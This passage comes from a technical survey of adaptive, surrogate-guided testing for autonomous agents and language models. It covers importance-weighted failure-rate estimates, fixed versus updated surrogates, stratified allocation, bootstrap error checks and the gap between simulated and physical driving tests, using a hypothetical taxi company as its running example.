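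The best surrogate was a group of neural networks trained from scratch, combined with a rule that selects scenarios on which the networks disagree even though each is fairly confident. The networks succeeded with at most 100 results, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that many parameters need many results. How hard the pattern is to learn probably matters more than the number of weights. Each scenario had only four variables, and each trial earned a graded score, for example half a point for moving towards the block and two points for grasping it, which carries much more information than a pass or a fail. The replay also assumed that the arm would always do the same thing in the same scenario, which a car with hidden modes would not.

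With even fewer tests, adaptation may not be worth attempting. Li and colleagues argue that 5 to 20 results tell an adaptive method too little about the car, and that choosing tests one at a time ignores how well they complement each other. Their method selects the whole set beforehand:

1. A network learns from four driver models which scenarios tend to have similar outcomes.
2. An optimiser searches for the set of tests that keeps the largest error in the crash rate, over all four models, as small as possible.
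3. The tester runs the set and averages the results. Each result gets a weight that reflects how many everyday scenarios resemble the one tested.

Most of the selected tests lie close to the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the four models differ. A few lie in the common, safe region and carry large weights. On three simulated cars from outside the library, the average error was 24% to 42% of the true crash rate with 5 tests and 13% to 23% with 20. Choosing 20 tests uniformly at random from the scenarios gave errors of 59% to 76%.

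Results from the robot arm and the 2020 cut-in study, which used 100 tests to correct its surrogate, suggest that updating becomes worthwhile somewhere between 20 and 100 tests when scenarios have few variables. Nobody has shown that a few hundred tests are enough to make it worthwhile for scenarios with 60 variables.

### Leaving the surrogate fixed

A tester can also use the surrogate to choose tests and never update it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) did this to estimate how well a language model sorts short texts, for instance into positive and negative film reviews.

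1. People label 50 random texts. The tester puts these examples into the prompt of a second language model, the surrogate. This takes no training, and the examples never change afterwards.
2. The surrogate and the model under test each assign a probability to every possible label of every text.
3. The tester draws texts for labelling, favouring those on which the surrogate expects the model under test to do badly.
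4. People label the selected texts, and a weighted average of the model's errors corrects for the uneven selection.

Suppose the model under test gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. If the surrogate agrees, the expected error (log loss) is 0.33. If the surrogate puts the probability at 30%, the expected error is 1.64, so the tester is five times as likely to select the review.

Across four datasets, four models under test and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random selection was 32%. Random selection would need about 47% more labels to reach the same error. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model under test with 70 billion.

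This surrogate predicts the correct answer, whereas the taxi company's predicts the agent's failures. Berrada and colleagues could run their model on every text beforehand, and most of the effort went into finding the correct answers. The company can recognise a crash without extra effort, but finding out what the car does takes a lot of work. A surrogate for correct answers needs no information about the model under test, so it has no surrogate-to-real gap in the company's sense.

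One of their further experiments is closer to the company's problem. All the correct labels were already known, and the aim was to run the model under test on as few texts as possible. The tester did not update the surrogate, and favoured texts on which the surrogate gave the correct label a low probability, much as the company might favour scenarios in which an open-source driving program crashes. This beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth, so the surrogate's errors were a useful guide to those of the model under test.

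Other findings also apply here. When the surrogate was too weak to help, the results were about as good as with random selection. This happened on a four-choice test with a surrogate that was right only 25% of the time, no better than guessing. As one safeguard, every text kept at least a tenth of the selection probability it would have had under random selection. IRTest's random tests serve a similar purpose. Estimates based on the surrogate's own predictions were mostly much worse than those based on real labels, so a crude surrogate should be used only to choose tests, not as a substitute for running them.

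The method clearly failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as its own surrogate on film reviews. After 400 labels, its squared error was 3.4 times that of random selection. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 reviews on which the model's error was largest, 75% had the wrong label, and the problem disappeared once they removed enough such reviews. For the taxi company, a faulty sensor that reports a crash in a seemingly safe scenario could cause a similar problem, because results from outside the critical set carry very large weights.

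Berrada and colleagues did not compare their fixed surrogate with one that kept learning, so their experiments do not show that updating is useless. For agents, the best evidence for fixed surrogates comes from DreamTest, but it had access to the training log, so its surrogate probably started with a smaller gap than one trained on another agent would have.

### Spreading tests over groups of scenarios

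Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method of Berrada and colleagues to models that write out whole answers, and found that it no longer beat random selection. The surrogate often gave a low selection probability to questions that were hard for the model under test. When the tester selected one of these questions, its large weight dominated the estimate.

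Their alternative uses the surrogate only to sort questions into groups. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest go into four groups of equal size according to how much the answers vary. The tester then draws questions at random within each group and weights each group's average by its size. The number of tests in group h is proportional to

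N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

where N_h is the number of questions in the group and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

For example, a budget of 70 tests might be divided between two groups of questions. The surrogate's answers are always consistent (p = 1) on the first group of 2,000 questions and less consistent (p = 0.6) on the second group of 1,000. The formula assigns 38 tests to the first group and 32 to the second, whereas a split by size would assign 47 and 23.

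With 70 labels, the method reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy on the four benchmarks, 22.9% on average. One of the models under test was GPT-5.4, with the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano as its surrogate. Liu and colleagues also calculated the best possible allocation, which requires knowing how much the target's results vary within each group. On one benchmark, their method came within about one percentage point of this allocation on average.

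The taxi company could run each scenario ten times with an open-source driving program and group the scenarios by how often the outcome changes. Even if the program were a poor guide, the estimate would still be right on average, because the company draws at random within each group.

This safety makes rare failures harder to find. Since the square root never exceeds 0.5, no scenario can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be tested as another, apart from rounding, whereas in the earlier example of IRTest's rule a critical scenario was 401 times as likely to be tested as a non-critical one. If the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios, 70 tests spread as evenly as grouping requires would almost certainly all be passes. Grouping suits a tester who wants to estimate how often a fairly common failure happens, such as an over-cautious car missing its exit, but a tester looking for rare crashes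 has to concentrate the tests much more.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the number of tests, how closely the library resembles the agent, and what the manufacturer provides. The taxi company has a simulated version of the car, so it could fine-tune a surrogate on 150,000 simulated runs and then keep it fixed for 50 tests on the track. At thirty seconds each, the simulated runs would take 52 days on one computer. The surrogate would still reflect the simulator's errors.

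A company unsure about its library can use its random tests to check which surrogate ranks the failures best. With 10,000 tests and an exploration share of 0.2, it would have 2,000 random results. At PredatorPrey's failure rate, these would contain at most about 66 failures, enough to notice a large difference between two surrogates. With 100 tests, it would have 20 random results, probably with no failures.

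The experiments on updating leave a wide gap between about 120 and 10,000 tests, so the limits in this table are rough:

| Tests available | What the tester has | What to do with the surrogate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | Driver models similar to the car, few variables | Choose all tests in advance | Simulated cut-ins |
| 50 to a few hundred | No library, few variables | Retrain a small surrogate after every test | Physical robot arm, replayed from records |
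| 50 to a few hundred | The manufacturer's training log | Train on the log, then leave fixed | Simulated parking, walking and driving |
| 50 to a few hundred | Several surrogate agents, many variables | Use an equal mixture and add random tests | Scores before testing in simulated games and walking |
| About 10,000 | A library with a close match | Reweight | Simulated games and walking |
| About 10,000 | A library of doubtful quality | Fine-tune the surrogate that ranks random results best | No direct comparison |
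| 150,000 | A library with a close match | Try both and compare them on random tests | Mixed results in simulated games and walking |
| 150,000 | One surrogate or a poor library | Fine-tune | Simulated games and walking, one surrogate each |
| Many simulated and few physical | A simulated version of the agent | Fine-tune in simulation, then leave fixed | No direct test |

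## What adaptively chosen tests can establish

A tester may want to find failures, estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, or learn how accurate the surrogate is. Adaptive testing directly serves the first aim, since a failure is valid evidence however the tester chose the scenario. The other two aims are harder because dangerous scenarios make up a much larger share of the tests than of ordinary use.

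### Why the share of failed tests is misleading

Suppose the taxi company compares two cars, drawing 20% of the tests at random from everyday scenarios and the rest from a critical set that contains 1% of those scenarios. Both cars fail in 30% of the scenarios in the critical set. Outside it, the first car never fails and the second fails 1% of the time. The first car fails in 24.1% of the tests and the second in 24.3%. In ordinary use, the first would fail in 0.3% of scenarios and the second in 1.3%, more than four times as often.

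The share of failed tests is just as uninformative about the surrogate. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned IRTest's surrogate for PredatorPrey with 5% random tests, this share rose to about 30% while recall fell to 0.144. A tester who saw only the rising share might conclude that the surrogate was covering more of the agent's failures. Yang and colleagues use the share to measure how efficiently a method finds failures, and it is a fair measure of that.

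### The weighted estimate

To estimate the failure rate μ, the tester has to undo the uneven selection. Multiplying and dividing each term of μ by q(s), the probability of testing scenario s, changes nothing:

μ = Σ p(s) f*(s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · f*(s)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each result counts with its importance weight p(s)/q(s). With n tests, the estimate is

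μ̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Yᵢ

Yᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a failure and 0 if it ends in a pass. The weight is wᵢ = p(sᵢ)/qᵢ(sᵢ), where qᵢ is the rule the tester followed for that test.

The estimate stays right on average even though the surrogate keeps changing. Once the first i − 1 results are in, the surrogate is fixed, and so is qᵢ. Averaged over all the scenarios that qᵢ might select, the next term is

Σ qᵢ(s) · [p(s)/qᵢ(s)] · f*(s) = μ

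This is true whatever the earlier results were. Every term therefore equals μ on average, and so does μ̂.

The proof requires the tester to fix the rule for choosing each test before seeing that test's result. The rule must also be able to select every scenario in which the agent could fail in ordinary use.

A company can easily break the condition about fixing the rule without noticing. Suppose the car crashes in a scenario outside the critical set, where the weight is 5. The company corrects the surrogate, which moves the scenario into the critical set, and then recalculates all the weights with the new surrogate. The crash now has a weight of about 0.0125, so it counts 400 times less because the company corrected the surrogate in response to it. The company should record each test's weight at the time of the test and never change it.

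The number of tests must not depend on the results either. Suppose a car fails in 1% of scenarios. A company that tests random scenarios until the first failure, then reports the failure rate as one divided by the number of tests, will report 4.7% on average. IRTest lets the tester decide when to stop, so a tester who wants to estimate μ should set the number of tests in advance.

The weights also correct only for the choice of scenarios, not for a hidden mode that the car enters more often on the road than in the tests.

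### When the tests leave out some crashes

In the AdaTE experiments with simulated overtaking, Yang and colleagues tested Vehicle I, which behaves like their normal driver model, in traffic designed to be dangerous for the conservative driver model alone. They weighted the results correctly, but the estimate did not converge to the vehicle's true crash rate because the tests did not cover all of its crashes.

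Their explanation is that the conservative model avoids crashes that Vehicle I does not. Traffic built around the conservative model therefore contains few or none of the situations in which only Vehicle I crashes. If the tests never produce those situations, the estimate converges to

μ − Σ p(s) f*(s), summed over the scenarios left out

When Yang and colleagues built the traffic from an equal mixture of all three driver models, the estimates for all three vehicles converged to the right values.

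A confidence interval does not reveal this error. Its width depends on the crashes that the tests produced, so it can narrow steadily around a crash rate that is too low. Yang and colleagues noticed the error because they had also estimated the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic, but a tester with the resources to do that would not need adaptive tests.

IRTest's random tests satisfy the coverage condition for every scenario in the everyday distribution, as long as the exploration share ε is above zero. However, the estimate becomes unstable.

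### One surprising failure

With ε = 0.05, each result outside the critical set has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. In 10,000 tests, a single failure there raises the estimate by 20/10,000 = 0.002. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, that increase is 20 times the true rate.

Suppose the critical set contains 1% of everyday scenarios and 90% of this car's failures. Only about 500 of the 10,000 tests are random, and the chance that any of them finds a failure outside the critical set is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the estimate is about 10% too low. If one of them does find such a failure, the estimate is more than twenty times the true value. These errors would cancel out over many repetitions, but the company runs its tests only once.

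Let R be the share of the failure rate μ that lies inside the critical set, which is the surrogate's recall. For rare failures, the variance of the weighted estimate, divided by the variance from the same number of purely random tests, is approximately

(1 − R)/ε + R · w

where w is the small weight inside the critical set. If w is close to zero, the weighted estimate beats random testing only when R is greater than about 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the critical set has to contain at least 95% of the failures.

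For the same car and 10,000 tests, the choice of ε has these effects:

| Exploration share ε | Failures found | Standard error, relative to the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86 | 142% |
| 0.2 | 72 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 46 | 47% |
| 0.77 | 21 | 41% |
| 1 (all tests random) | 1 | 100% |

The best share for estimating the failure rate is about 0.77, but it yields only a quarter as many failures as a share of 0.05. A company that wants both a good estimate and many failures has to compromise or split its budget. The company also does not know R beforehand, so it cannot calculate the best share.

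The settings that Yang and colleagues recommend for fine-tuning would be a poor choice for estimating failure rates. At the end of testing, the critical sets contained only 24% to 51% of the agents' failures. With ε = 0.2, weighted estimates based on these critical sets would have roughly 2.5 to 4 times the variance of estimates from random tests. This does not contradict their results, because they designed IRTest to find failures and use importance weights only in training.

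Weighting works much better when the surrogate is accurate. If every scenario had a deterministic outcome and the tester could select only the failing ones, in their everyday proportions, every test would fail and carry a weight equal to the failure rate μ, so a single test would give the exact rate. After correcting its surrogate, the 2020 cut-in study came close enough to this ideal to need only 21 tests for its estimate.

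### Testing from a fixed pool

The weights so far apply only when the tester can draw the same scenario more than once. If the company has a fixed pool of recorded scenarios and runs each at most once, the selection probabilities change as the pool empties. Berrada and colleagues handle this with LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced in 2021.

After m − 1 tests, the tester already has results for those scenarios and only has to estimate the total for the rest. Dividing the next result by its selection probability gives an unbiased estimate of that total. Each step thus provides its own estimate for the whole pool, and LURE combines these estimates so that every test has an average weight of 1. For a pool of N scenarios and a budget of M tests, the weight of test m is

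v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability with which the tester selected this scenario from those still in the pool. The final estimate is the average of the weighted results.

With 1,000 scenarios and 100 tests, each scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected first under random selection, and the one selected gets a weight of 1. If the surrogate makes that scenario ten times as likely to be selected, its weight is 0.19, and if the surrogate makes it a tenth as likely, its weight is 9.1. If the company runs the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the exact average of the results.

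LURE estimates the average for the pool, which may differ from the failure rate in ordinary use. If a car fails in one in 10,000 everyday scenarios, a random pool of 10,000 scenarios has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case even a perfect estimate would be zero.

### Estimating the error from a single run

A tester who has run only one series of tests also needs to know how far off the estimate could be. Berrada and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap, which reuses the results already collected:

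1. Multiply each result by its LURE weight.
2. Draw as many of these weighted results as there were tests, at random and with repeats allowed, and average them.
3. Repeat step 2 a thousand times. The variance of the thousand averages estimates the squared error of the original estimate.

They checked the method on text-classification tasks for language models by repeating the whole testing process 100 times. Their introduction reports that the approximate 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean squared error 88% of the time. The detailed results put this at about 94% for most runs once the tester has at least 100 labels. The error estimates were less accurate with fewer labels, which may explain part of the difference. Neither figure measures how often an interval contained the loss the tester wanted to estimate.

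The method has no theoretical guarantee of converging to the true error. An ordinary bootstrap assumes independent results, but in active testing each selection depends on the earlier ones. Berrada and colleagues therefore offer it as a practical indicator, and found some cases where it failed.

Rare failures are a bigger problem for the bootstrap than dependence, because it can only resample results the tester has seen. In the example with ε = 0.05 and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 99.5% of test series contain no failure outside the critical set, so their resampled versions contain none either. For these series, the bootstrap would put the standard error at about 11% of the estimate, when it is really 142% of the true rate. The language-model experiments avoided this problem because they measured a graded loss, which is above zero for nearly every text, so each label carried some information.

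A simple upper limit on the rate of failures the company has missed is safer. If m random tests outside the critical set all pass, the failure rate there is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. After 500 passes, the limit is 0.6%, or 60 times the total failure rate in the example. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 random tests without a failure.

### Checking the surrogate with random tests

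Yang and colleagues scored IRTest's surrogates on 200,000 extra tests, more than the whole test budget. The random tests can be used to check the surrogate on everyday scenarios without extra tests. With 10,000 tests and ε = 0.2, about 2,000 are random. If the car fails in 1% of everyday scenarios, about 20 of these random tests are failures. If the surrogate flagged ten of them, its estimated recall would be 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.73, so it might miss anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three quarters of all failures. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 384 failures, which would require about 38,400 random tests and therefore 192,000 tests in total.

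The targeted tests can improve the estimate of recall a little. They give an accurate failure rate for the critical set, so only the failure rate outside it has to come from the random tests. In this example, combining the two kinds of test reduces the standard error of recall from 0.11 to about 0.08. Precision is much easier to estimate, since 8,000 targeted tests determine it to within about one percentage point.

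These calculations assume that the surrogate stayed the same throughout and was not trained on the tests used to score it. IRTest satisfies neither assumption, because it keeps training the surrogate on all the results, including the random ones. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring each batch with the surrogate that selected it, before using the batch for training. But if the surrogate is corrected every 5,000 tests, each version is scored on only about 1,000 random tests, with about ten failures among them, and the final version is not scored on any unless the tester runs another batch.

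The tester could instead keep all random results out of the training data and use them as an independent check on every version of the surrogate. However, the surrogate would then learn only from scenarios it already rated as dangerous, and the experiments without exploration suggest that this can make it worse. The tester could compromise by holding back half of the random results, but in this example that would leave only ten failures for the check.

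The check soon becomes much less useful as failures get rarer. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the 2,000 random tests contain 0.2 failures on average, so the company would learn how often the surrogate raises false alarms but almost nothing about how many failures it misses.

### Does the surrogate hold up in new runs?

A surrogate can predict an agent's behavior well in held-out tests and still fail in situations that the tests did not include. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, distinguish these two kinds of accuracy more carefully than most work on surrogates. They simulated groups of 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of where the others are and moves forward, moves back or stays. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model, so they trained surrogates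 to predict the probability of each action.

They evaluated the surrogates at four levels:

1. **Repeatability.** Does the agent respond in the same way when it sees the same situation in a second batch of queries?
2. **Held-out situations.** Can the surrogate predict responses to situations of the same kind that were not in its training data?
3. **Coverage.** Does the training data include situations similar to those that arise when the agents interact, and did the agent respond consistently to similar situations?
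4. **New runs.** Can a surrogate that no longer changes predict complete runs that it played no part in producing?

One surrogate used a short numerical summary of the positions, and the other two each used a different kind of histogram. All three predicted held-out situations well enough to pass. The two histogram surrogates then failed the coverage check, and Ezaki and colleagues stopped testing them.

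The summary surrogate had adequate coverage, but a check on situations from real runs showed that it predicted agents would stay put in some situations where they actually moved. Ezaki and colleagues revised the surrogate, froze it and compared it with 44 new runs. On average, its predictions of the agents' actions and final alignment improved, but its predictions of some measured outcomes did not.

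These surrogates imitate an agent's actions, so an early mistake changes every later situation in the run. DreamTest's imagined episodes have the same weakness. IRTest's surrogate predicts only whether a test will fail. Its errors therefore can't build up within a run, but they influence which tests it learns from next.

The four levels are still useful to the taxi company. It can repeat some old scenarios to see whether the car has changed, for example after a software update. IRTest's 200,000 scoring tests belong to the second level because they measure how well the surrogate predicts outcomes in new scenarios for the same agent in the same simulator. The coverage check needs no further runs of the car. The company can record traffic in the city where the taxis will operate and look for scenarios unlike any it has tested. If very similar tests had different outcomes, the surrogate may be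 missing a variable, such as the car's hidden mode. For the fourth level, the company would freeze the surrogate, record its predictions for a new set of scenarios, and only then run them.

### Failures that do not carry over to the physical car

Even a surrogate that passes all four levels in a simulator may be wrong about the physical car. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on the same tasks in simulation and with a small physical car on indoor tracks. One, an end-to-end system, is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other, a modular system, detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and steers along it.

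They also tried two intermediate setups. In one, the physical car drives while its software receives only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane:

| | Physical car | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
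|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the bend, the simulator wrongly made the end-to-end system look unsafe and the modular system look safe. In the unfamiliar room, it missed every failure of the end-to-end system. No failures occurred in any setup on an easier course, or when the modular system drove in the unfamiliar room.

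To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did. Errors in detecting the obstacles had therefore caused the failures, and these errors had not appeared in simulation because the simulator's sensor data was too clean.

The comparisons use few runs. A difference as large as 0 of 5 versus 5 of 5 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons, but one as large as 4 of 8 versus 0 of 8 would arise about once in thirteen. Mixed reality matched the physical car's failure counts in every case, which is encouraging, but matching counts in eight runs do not establish equal failure rates. Mixed reality also needs a physical car, so it cannot supply the 150,000 tests that IRTest used.

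If the taxi company fine-tuned a surrogate for the end-to-end system in such a simulator, the surrogate would direct track tests to the bend, where the physical car passes, and away from unfamiliar surroundings, where it fails. More simulated tests would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty in both settings. The weighted estimate would also converge to the simulated car's failure rate.

Few studies measure how often this happens. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, when it reports failures that do not occur in reality. Of these studies, 107 compare sensor data or perception and 96 compare driving behaviour, such as speeds and paths. Only 34 report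 safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass or fail results or how often a human had to take over.

Most of the evidence concerns whether a simulator looks or moves like the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that narrowing these gaps between simulation and reality does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests produce the same verdicts. A simulator might reproduce camera images very well and still leave out a reflection that would make a real car fail to detect an obstacle.

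The taxi company can use its track tests to look for both kinds of error. Repeating simulated failures on the track reveals false alarms, but finding false confidence also requires running scenarios that the simulated car passed. If the company reserves 25 of its 50 track tests for a random sample of those scenarios and the physical car passes them all, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the car would fail fewer than about 11% of all the scenarios the simulated car passed.
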